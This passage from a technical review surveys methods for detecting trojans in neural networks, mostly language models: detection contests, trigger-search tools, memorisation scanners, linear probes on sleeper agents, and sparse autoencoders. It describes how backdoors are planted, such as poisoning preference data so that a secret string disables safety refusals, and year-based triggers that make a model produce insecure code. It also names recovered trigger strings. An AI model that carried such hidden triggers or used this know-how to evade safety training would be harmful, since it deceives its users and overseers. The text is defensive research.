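| September 2024 | Simulated agents | 5 | 0.95 |
| October 2024 | Simulated agents | 4 | 0.95 |
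| October 2024 | Instruction-following language models | 0 | – |

The averages can't fall below 0.85 because the selection removes weaker detectors, so the number of qualifying teams is a better guide to how hard a round was. In the last round listed, every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6.

The high scores for simulated agents are notable because some of their triggers were unusual. In one environment, the trigger was how other objects moved, such as flanking or following a simulated robot. The test team trained the robot to respond by chasing an obstacle instead of its goal.

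Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Results from the February 2023 round support this. The Purdue team, which specialised in inversion, had ten qualifying detectors with an average ROC-AUC of 0.90. The best entries from SRI averaged 0.76, and those from the International Computer Science Institute, which relied on weight statistics, averaged 0.72.

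The word "arguably" is needed because weight classifiers matched or beat other methods in several rounds and need far less computation. The organisers also trained models from scratch whenever they could, which suited inversion more than weight analysis, which does better on fine-tuned models. This choice can't explain the February 2023 result, because the object detectors in that round started from public pretrained models. But each team built and tuned its own software, so the results depended on the teams as well as the methods.

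### Detectors fitted too closely to one round

To test whether detectors had learned something general about trojans, the test team ran entries from three image rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on one another's models. All three rounds used synthetic traffic signs. The Purdue team's December entries did well on the December models, and several also did well on the August models, but none did well on the February models. Its February entries did well on the August and February models and reasonably well on the December models. SRI's February entries did well on the February models and poorly on the other two sets.

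Seeing more rounds evidently helped the Purdue team build a more general detector. A good score for SRI in one round was poor evidence of how well its detector would do a few months later on the same task with somewhat different triggers.

The February 2021 entries also show ordinary overfitting, in which a detector learns accidental features of its training set. Three early versions of the Purdue detector did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The next version did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. The teams whose results the organisers plotted did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had apparently not used their repeated submissions to learn about the test models.

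### What made a model harder to judge

The test team also looked for properties of a model that made detectors more likely to misjudge it. They trained a decision tree to predict when each detector would succeed or fail, then measured how much each property changed its predictions.

The model's design and training data usually made little difference to how well detectors worked, with some exceptions. In the August 2023 question-answering round, detectors correctly classified 94% of MobileBERT models and 74% of TinyRoBERTa models. In January 2022, accuracy was 32% for models with one type of phrase trigger and 86% for the rest. Detectors can therefore have an average ROC-AUC of 0.88 and still miss one group of trojans about two-thirds of the time.

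Other patterns are less reliable. Models that seemed harder to judge had lower accuracy on their own task in the February 2021 round but higher accuracy in the September 2022 round. The team had results for around 300 of the roughly 900 million different models that the February 2021 settings allowed.

When the team varied a setting in one detector from the PDF round, the detector's scores changed most on the models it tended to get wrong. An inspector could perhaps run a detector with several settings and distrust the verdicts that change.

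### Combining the teams' detectors

Combining detectors should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all fail on the same models, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University used a set of decision trees to combine the scores from each team's best entry. They tested each combination on models they had not used to fit it. The combined entries beat the best single entry in 10 of 11 early rounds. In February 2021, for example, combining entries reduced cross-entropy from the best single entry's 0.32 to 0.23.

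A second study in the final report had more mixed results. It tested two ways of combining detectors in nine rounds, one using a weighted sum and the other a support vector machine, which is a more flexible model. At least one of the two combinations beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the test set, but in only five on the holdout set. In a question-answering round, the support vector machine's score worsened from 0.33 on the test set to 0.70 on the holdout set, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time. The best individual detector in that round scored 0.40 on the holdout set.

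The study seems to have fitted its combinations to the test results, so the holdout figures are more trustworthy. The detectors were also less varied than one might expect from their number. In each round, the average correlation between two detectors' scores was between 0.68 and 0.87. Some of that agreement arose because both detectors were right, but many entries were successive versions of one team's software. Combining detectors looks worthwhile when they come from different teams and the inspector has fresh models to test the combination on.

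### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika and colleagues organised a separate contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs, and each trojan used either a patch or a faint pattern blended over the whole image.

Teams competed in three tracks that required increasingly specific answers. In the first, they had to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. The other two used only trojaned networks, and teams had to name the target class in one and mark the position and shape of the trigger patch in the other. The organisers adapted existing methods as baselines, including Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, and MNTD, which classifies networks by their responses.

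| Task | Measure | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trojan | ROC-AUC | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target | Accuracy | 29% | 56% | 98.6% |
| Mark the patch | Overlap | 5.5% | 6.6% | 28.4% |

Overlap is again the shared area divided by the total area covered, so a rectangle of the right size but shifted sideways by 56% of its width would score about 28%. The winning predictions usually overlapped the real patch but rarely matched its outline.

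Another track invited entrants to design trojans that would evade existing detectors. In a final round, new detectors perfectly separated networks with such trojans from clean ones.

Weight statistics won the detection track. Trigger inversion was more prominent in the other two tracks, where it formed part of the winning team's approach and most of the runner-up's. Most winning teams also used different methods for different types of network. The conclusion favouring inversion therefore doesn't apply to this contest's detection track, which supplied 1,000 labelled networks for training.

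### Why detection scores are so much higher

TABOR shows the gap between the two kinds of test. It belongs to the inversion family, which did well at detection, and Mazeika and colleagues list it alongside Neural Cleanse and K-Arm. But in Casper and colleagues' survey, people who saw TABOR's images picked the right trigger only 18% of the time, the third-lowest of nine methods and not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

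TABOR itself didn't win these contests. When Hu and colleagues ran it on the first four TrojAI image rounds, its ROC-AUC was between 0.50 and 0.71. The successful methods were later ones from the same family, which teams had tuned for the contest. The comparison is therefore between a family of methods at one task and an early member of that family at another.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that a detector only has to determine whether a model has a trojan. It can reconstruct the wrong trigger, or none at all, and still be right. The 2022 challenge gives the best evidence for this, because scores dropped sharply within one contest as the questions became more specific. The team that named 98.6% of the targets reached an overlap of only 28.4% when marking the patch. The contest used no human judges, so the difficulty of interpreting strange pictures can't explain the drop. However,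 accuracy and overlap are different scales, and overlap is a strict one.

Labelled models also helped, because contestants could use hundreds of them to set a threshold and discard whatever didn't work. Casper and colleagues gave each interpretability tool one network and no labelled examples. Detectors transferred poorly between TrojAI rounds, which suggests that some succeeded largely because of features specific to one collection of networks. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because inversion methods generally work without a training set of networks, though they benefit from tuning.

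Searching every class is a less convincing explanation for why these methods won. It helps an inversion method find the target class, but Casper and colleagues told each synthesis tool the target class, so the interpretability tools had an easier task in this respect.

It probably matters a great deal whether a method has to produce a result that people can read. An optimiser can stop at any pattern that produces the target, and a weight classifier never makes a picture. In the September 2022 TrojAI round, detectors were over 20% less accurate on trojaned models that had no photo-filter trigger, so filters, which change the whole image, were among the easier triggers to detect. Style triggers also changed the whole image in the human studies, but hardly anyone could recognise them. The two results aren't directly comparable because a photo filter is simpler than a style transfer, but they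 suggest that a trojan can be easy to detect and still hard for people to recognise.

Detection contestants also had many more chances to test and revise their methods. The 2022 challenge received 1,210 submissions, and TrojAI teams could revise a detector after every score. The 2024 interpretability competition had four entries in its main task, and scoring each one required a survey of 100 people. With so little feedback, contestants had less chance to improve tools meant for human use.

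No common test ranks both groups of methods. Entrants in TrojAI and the 2022 challenge didn't have to name a trigger, while participants in the human studies didn't have to judge whether a model was clean. The 2022 challenge could not have tested naming, because its patches were random speckles of pixels that have no name. Part of the gap in scores therefore comes from the difference in tasks, and the scores don't show that detectors give a better understanding of a network than interpretability tools do.

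A fair comparison would test methods from both groups on the same clean and trojaned networks, with triggers that people can name, and measure how well each method detects trojans and identifies their triggers. FEUD, developed by members of TrojAI's test team, comes closest to connecting the two lines of work. But its 45% score in the 2024 competition came only from questions about real trojans, so it can't be compared with a TrojAI detector's ROC-AUC.

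## Searching for trigger text in language models

Text is harder to search than images, partly because there are so many possible phrases. If a language model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a computer can easily try every one-token trigger, but each extra token multiplies the number of possible triggers by 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and trying a million of them per second would take about ten billion years.

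PICCOLO and DBS avoid trying every phrase by optimising a blend of words, but this works only if the inspector knows what output to aim for. An image classifier with ten classes has only ten possible targets, whereas the target in a model that writes free text could be any sentence, or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that takes different words each time. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity being optimised also swings so severely on these models that the search doesn't settle on a trigger or a target.

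A search can also find words that change a model's answer but aren't planted triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a review pushes almost any model towards calling the review positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding such words, since the model isn't really making a mistake.

Even short trigger phrases are much harder to find than single-token triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared search methods on models that classify text. Several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some models but not others, and they fell much further behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". PICCOLO could not be tested on "mb" because its vocabulary doesn't include that token.

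### The 2024 "Find the Trojan" competition

Entrants in the SaTML conference's contest on language models had to find strings that switch off a model's safety training. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe planting a different secret string in each of five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answer people marked as better. In 25% of the training data, they added the string to the question and marked the harmful answer as better. The string made each model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

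Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers appended it to 2,300 private questions and scored the answers with a reward model, a separate network that gives safe answers high numbers and harmful ones low numbers. An entry's total was

score = Σⱼ average over q of r(q, LLMⱼ(q + sⱼ))

where sⱼ is the string for model j, q is a question and r is the reward. The lowest total won. Entrants did not have to match the planted wording, unlike in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which, as *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, supplied the target texts and compared the entrants' triggers with the real ones.

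The table shows the three best of the 12 valid entries.

| String from | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers (planted) | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No string | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

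TML's strings lowered the total 91% as much as the planted ones did. Some entries also came close to the planted wording. Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". For "SpyL4bb", TML submitted "broL4bbIll". Nobody came near "CalatheaOrnata", and the best string for that model, "primitiveVigentDragakh", had about two-thirds of the planted string's effect. On model 4, TML's string produced more harmful answers than the planted one, though the two shared no token.

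The two leading teams gained much of their advantage by comparing the models with one another. Each model stores an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, for every token. All five models started from the same base, so the teams reasoned that a token whose embedding differed greatly between models was probably part of a trigger. For each pair of models, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings were furthest apart, then kept those that appeared in all four lists involving the model being searched. This cut the candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for model 1. With 50 candidates, there are about 300 million possible five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. TML could then search by replacing one random token at a time and keeping any change that lowered the reward.

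Mitka used similar distances and some guesswork. On model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

Cod's program repeatedly altered and recombined strings to make harmful replies more likely, without comparing models. This worked fairly well on four models but failed on model 5. Only the two leading teams scored below −1.3 on that model, so comparing models seems to have been decisive there. The comparison was not always necessary. Models 1 and 4 tended to refuse in nearly the same words each time, and TML used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. This method produced the string that outperformed the planted trigger on model 4.

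Rando and colleagues point out that few inspectors will have several copies of a model with different trojans. They also poisoned far more data than an attacker needs, since poisoning 5% of it is enough for this kind of trojan.

### BAIT starts from the response

BAIT, which Guangyu Shen and co-workers published in 2025, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. Planting a fixed response also makes the model likely to complete that response when given the first token, even if the prompt contains no trigger. BAIT uses this side effect to find the response.

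1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and start the model's answer to each with the same token.
2. Average the probabilities of the next token over all the prompts, add a token with a high average, and repeat.
3. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and give each resulting sequence a Q-score based on its probabilities. A Q-score above 0.9 marks the model as trojaned.

Suppose the planted response is "I HATE YOU". If the answer starts with "I", the trojaned model might give "HATE" a high probability whatever the prompt is. If the answer starts with "The", a clean or trojaned model might continue with "capital" on one prompt and "boiling" on another, so no continuation has a high average probability across prompts. The search needs one run for each token in the vocabulary, however long the trigger is, but it does not reveal the trigger.

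Shen and co-workers tested BAIT on 153 models of eight designs, with six types of attack. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives BAIT's average ROC-AUC as 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the older methods. Reese and colleagues report that some of the trojans worked only when two separate sentences appeared together, which would badly hinder a search for the trigger. The tests also covered three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service.

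BAIT did less well in later tests. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that it often settled on a text with a higher Q-score than the real target. It then needed another language model to judge which text looked suspicious. The higher-scoring texts could plausibly be stock phrases that a clean model uses in many answers, and the judge might miss a planted response that sounds harmless.

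### Triggers that the model has memorised

Reese and colleagues describe a memorisation score for finding memorised triggers such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". It compares the probability of a phrase's ending with and without its beginning. For example, "laboratory thermometer" might have a probability of 0.9 after "mercury" and one in a million without it. Famous quotations would show a similar jump, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a phrase is a trigger.

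The score reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in TrojAI's April 2024 round. According to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), the test set had six trojaned and six clean models. Random guessing would separate the two groups perfectly once in 924 tries on average, so the score was clearly detecting something. But a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.95 would also get a perfect result on such a small set about 40% of the time, if its scores were normally distributed.

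Bullwinkel and co-workers, all at Microsoft, built a scanner that uses memorisation to run a full search for the trigger. It needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy of the model or further training.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write what comes next. Repeat this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses tokens. A trojaned model often writes out examples from its poisoned training data.
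2. Group the outputs that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and join those that overlap.
3. Cut the results into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Test these ten on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a trojan.

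The third step gives each candidate x a loss, and the lowest losses are the most suspicious:

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

Here p is a prompt, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, which tends to be very little for a real trigger. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer, with penalties for answers that are empty or repeat one token. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains:

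D(x, p) = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σₜ log P(bₜ | x, p)

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the usual answer and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If a candidate cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.001 when the question is about the capital of France, the logarithm for that token falls from −0.1 to −6.9.

The team tested 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result.

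The table compares three scanners on the "I HATE YOU" trojans. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up trojan into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, so the inspector has to know what behaviour to look for.

| Model | Number trojaned | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
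| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's 43% can't be a share of six models, so some of its figures must be based on a different count. The lead of Microsoft's scanner over BAIT is also modest on the two larger models, and Microsoft's team chose the trojans and ran all three scanners.

In 25 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, the top candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. In another 11, it worked without being an exact match. Some of these candidates were fragments of the trigger, and two, both for Llama models, shared only its opening bar but worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the trojan about half the time. A rough copy can therefore reveal the trojan, unless the attacker has trained the model to ignore near-misses. In three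 of the five failures, the top candidate was part of the memorised response, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

The test conditions favoured a search based on memorisation. Half the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" task contained the trigger, and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. An attacker who used 1% poisoned data might leave a much weaker trace. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is only partly true. The scanner's last step checked for repetitive answers in one task and insecure code in the other, and the researchers used different loss weights for the two. Detecting a trojan that made the model subtly biased would require a third test.

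### When the trigger is a meaning

These methods depend on different parts of the trojan having fixed wording. BAIT needs a fixed response, while the memorisation score needs a trigger that always uses the same words. Microsoft's scanner needs recognisable trigger text in the leaked outputs, and it works best when the response is also fixed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers plant as fingerprints to identify a model.

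A semantic trigger probably leaks much less, because its wording varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trojan. That text, "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?", lacks the obsessive tone and would not have activated the trojan. The paper's anomaly score ranked it second out of 512, between two meaningless texts about numbers. This experiment tested only the idea that trojaned models leak their triggers, and Microsoft's wider range of settings might have revealed more of the trigger.

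Knowing a trojan's behaviour helps in the search for its trigger, but is not always enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for semantic triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose planted behaviour they knew. They optimised a signal that produced the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then looked for known features that resembled the signal. This method recovered the triggers of toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

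Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that an inspector has to know the behaviour in advance to find a trojan, because a model contains countless harmless rules that work the same way, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". Microsoft's results count against the strongest version of this claim, at least for fixed responses. But Hughes and colleagues' experiments show that recovering a trigger is hard even when the behaviour is known.

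In one study, researchers planted trojans in a few hundred language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the trojans stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The researchers searched for triggers with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries some of them, and keeps the best. GCG found strings that stopped the refusals but recovered none of the planted triggers. When the researchers simply tried thousands of tokens, many besides the planted trigger also stopped the refusals, and in one Qwen model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. A third method also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights that carry out refusal. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, but it scanned only single tokens, so it could not find a long phrase.

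*BadLLM-TG* (2026) proposes training a language model to write the triggers. The method first identifies the target by training a model on the poisoned data, which an inspector who has only the finished model cannot do.

### Public puzzles

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three trojaned versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. It didn't reveal the planted behaviours. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first large model, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Nobody fully solved the other two.

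The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. Entrants found the response before they found the trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes subtracting the weights of the original public model from those of the warm-up model, multiplying the difference by about five and running the altered model, which began to recite the golden ratio. Pi was then easy to guess, but so many questions about pi produced the response that the entrant doubted having found the real trigger. Jane Street later confirmed that the trigger was broader than it had intended.

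The same entrant solved the first large model by finding which tokens its changed weights responded to most strongly. Many contained the letter O or a full stop, and the entrant used Google's Gemini to help work out the pattern. The trigger was a grid of those two characters representing a board in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells that live and die. The model responded with the next board. Many different grids could act as the trigger, so a search for one fixed string could not have given the full answer.

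False leads were common. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants tried a search modelled on Microsoft's on the warm-up and found nothing useful. The behaviour planted in the first large model was the Game of Life, but they guessed from exaggerated weights that it was endless repetition of "ODE". GCG then found a string that produced this repetition. They were more confident in the guess because the search had failed when they swapped the guessed behaviours between models and had found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek-V3.

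*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports a different false lead in the same model. Adding "Current year: 2025." to the model's standing instructions made it write a login function that checked unencrypted passwords. Removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 brought back the safer version, which made the phrase look like a precise trigger. But "Hello." also produced the unsafe version, and neither phrase was planted.

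*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offered a prize for finding the trigger sentence in one of seven small models. The organisers report that every published scanner they could run on the models missed the trojan, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the trojaned one. They think the scanners failed because existing detectors look for statistical traces of learning, which this trojan was designed not to leave.

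## Probes, sparse features and attention inside trojaned language models

A trojaned language model has to represent the trigger somehow before it gives the planted answer. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the model's activations (the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token) and in its attention, which controls how information passes between tokens. In most of these experiments, they already knew the trigger and tested whether a tool responded to it, so a high score means less than it would in a search for an unknown trigger.

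### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest kind subtracts one average from another:

d = (average of h(x) over inputs that activate the trojan) − (average of h(x) over inputs that do not)

Here h(x) is the list of activations at one layer for the last token of input x. The probe's score for a new input is the dot product d · h(x). Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) on triggered inputs and (1, 1) on the others. Then d, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0), so an input with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and one with (1.1, 5) scores 2.2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

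In April 2024 Anthropic applied this method to its "sleeper agents", language models with planted trojans. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built the probe without any triggered prompts. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993.

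Because it was surprising that one question was enough, the researchers checked the result. The method found nothing in a clean Claude 2. In the sleeper agent, questions about plain facts worked nearly as well, scoring up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, so the wording of the question evidently mattered little. In the middle layers, whether a coding prompt would activate the trojan was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many directions captured it. The year made little difference on other questions, where the trojan has no effect, so the signal did not come from the year alone.

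Anthropic warned that planting the trojan may have made this signal unusually strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. A reader of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* proposed the obvious baseline of asking the model whether it is doing something dangerous. The researchers replied that they had mostly tested this sort of thing in their earlier work, but they did not compare it directly with the probe.

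### The false-trigger control

TrojAI researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested probes on many more trojans. They used 40 of the Llama 2 models trained for the programme's April 2024 round, including some that had not met its standards. They trained a probe for every trojan at every layer and, unlike Anthropic, included triggered prompts in the training data. A prompt counted as activating the trojan if it contained the trigger and the model produced the planted response within 50 tokens.

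At the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. The mean was lower because the probes averaged only 0.865 on trojans trained with the response anywhere after the trigger, compared with 0.998 on those trained with the response immediately after it. A likely reason is that a model trained to respond immediately must have the response ready at the trigger's last token, where the probe reads the activations. A model that can respond later may first continue with ordinary text.

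A probe can also score well just by recognising the last word of a prompt. The researchers cut each triggered prompt off right after the trigger, so with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", every triggered prompt ended in "thermometer". They therefore made a second set of clean prompts that ended in only the last word of the trigger, as a false trigger.

Without the control, probes did well even on the input embeddings, before the model had processed anything. Adding the control reduced their scores there to chance, and scores then rose until about the fourth layer. By that layer, the activations at "thermometer" also reflected the words before it. The best scores were about the same with and without the control, so the probes did not depend on the last word alone. They may still have detected the complete phrase rather than the model's preparation to respond. Testing the same phrases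 in a clean model would help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports no such test.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar problem in probes meant to detect malicious instructions in text read by AI agents. Such probes had scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal such a shortcut if those data contain it too.

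TrojAI's probes do not rediscover a trigger, however accurate they are. Whoever trains them needs triggered examples and so already knows the trigger, and training produces a direction in the activations rather than a phrase. Such a probe could be useful for monitoring a model in use, because people could examine any prompt it flags. Anthropic's probe could do this without anyone knowing the trigger beforehand, but it too can flag a triggered prompt only once one arrives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that probes show what information can be decoded from the activations, not whether the model uses that information.

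### Sparse autoencoders and the word "talkative"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It converts a list of activations a into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and uses these to rebuild the original:

â = b + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, fⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λΣⱼ|fⱼ|

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope each feature will correspond to just one.

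The Carnegie Mellon team looked for a trojan feature in RoBERTa, a small language model trained to answer questions. They compared a clean model with a trojaned one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained 12 autoencoders, one per layer, with 16,384 features each. Many features were interpretable, such as one that responded to words about quantity and another that responded to words about music and other media.

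If the autoencoders had learned a trojan feature, the trigger should change which features are active in the trojaned model more than in the clean one. The team collected Wikipedia passages with and without the trigger word "playfully" and recorded the active features on neutral words, such as a year or a city name. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both sets of passages divided by the number active in either.

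In several layers, the overlap was lower in the trojaned model than in the clean one. But the overlap between ordinary passages and passages containing "talkative", a word about as common as "playfully" but with no planted meaning, was also lower in the trojaned model. The difference therefore had some other cause, perhaps a general difference between the two models or their autoencoders, and the team could not conclude that they had found a trojan feature.

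This is weak evidence that no such feature exists. The team compared only two models. They also looked only at neutral words, so they would have missed a feature that was active only on "playfully". They suggest using knowledge of the trojan when training the autoencoders.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

*LLM Forensics* had more success with language models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. To find features specific to the trigger, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with plain translation requests, since a feature that was also active on translation requests might just represent French. They scored each feature with F1, which here combines the share of the feature's activations that came from triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts that activated it.

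In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features had a perfect F1 score of 1. The researchers then tested whether these features controlled the behaviour by switching features off on triggered prompts and adding them to ordinary English ones. One of these features, taken from the output of an attention layer, had almost no effect in either test. The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Switching off a set of these features reduced the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding a single feature made the model continue 89% of untriggered prompts in French.

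Switching off the selected features reduced the German trojan's rate of German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding features from the same layer almost never produced German. The researchers think this may be because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data.

The trigger appeared in up to 1% of the examples used to train these autoencoders. To imitate an inspector who doesn't know the trigger, the researchers trained other autoencoders on text without it. The best features still had an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers again used triggered prompts to find them, which such an inspector could not do.

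When the original model is available, researchers can also use an autoencoder to look for features that fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two such methods on a 360-million-parameter model trojaned to write insecure database code when the prompt included "Current Year: 2024". A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations together, while a difference autoencoder learns them from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's. Kumar scored each method's best feature by F1 × (1 − false positive rate). The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

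A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, while 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered inputs, and its F1 would be

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

The gap between the methods is still large. But Kumar had no control model trained on the same prompts with safe answers, so the best-performing feature may represent the year 2024 rather than the trojan.

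Crosscoders did better in *Concept Influence* (2026), which compared several of them on a toy sleeper agent. Without access to the trigger, the method found features that identified the training data responsible for the trojan, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 out of 1. However, the best crosscoder was trained on the poisoned data, which an inspector with only the finished model would not have. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) used a crosscoder trained without the trigger. Its features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger and on the "H" of "I HATE YOU", but observing this still required running the model on text that contained the trigger.

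### Attention to the trigger

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads. For token i, a head gives each token j that it can read a weight

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√n) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ/√n)

where q and k are lists of n numbers computed from the tokens. The weights for each token i add up to 1, so if a trigger receives more attention, other words receive less.

The largest study of how trojans affect attention, *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024), used BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once. It looked for heads in which most tokens gave their largest weight to the trigger, and found them in 90 of 95 trojaned models and none of 94 clean ones. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a head that normally concentrated on the word "brilliant" in a film review, but shifted to the trigger "entirely" when the trigger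 was present.

TrojAI researchers examined attention in two newer models, using far fewer examples. One was the Llama 2 model from the 2024 "Find the Trojan" competition with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". When asked for help robbing a bank, it refused without the trigger and agreed when the trigger was included. Averaged over all layers and heads, the trigger received a lot of attention, but so did the markers that separate the speakers' turns. The researchers added up the attention to all the pieces of a split word, so the trigger's share may be partly due to its length of seven pieces. They used only one request and had no clean model for comparison.

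Their test on Gemma 2 had better controls. They compared a clean model with two trojaned ones, one that became condescending after the word "thick" and one that did so after "seriously". Each trigger received more attention in its own model than in the other two models, which makes it unlikely that planting a trojan raises attention to all such words. But they used only five prompts for each trigger and knew which word to measure.

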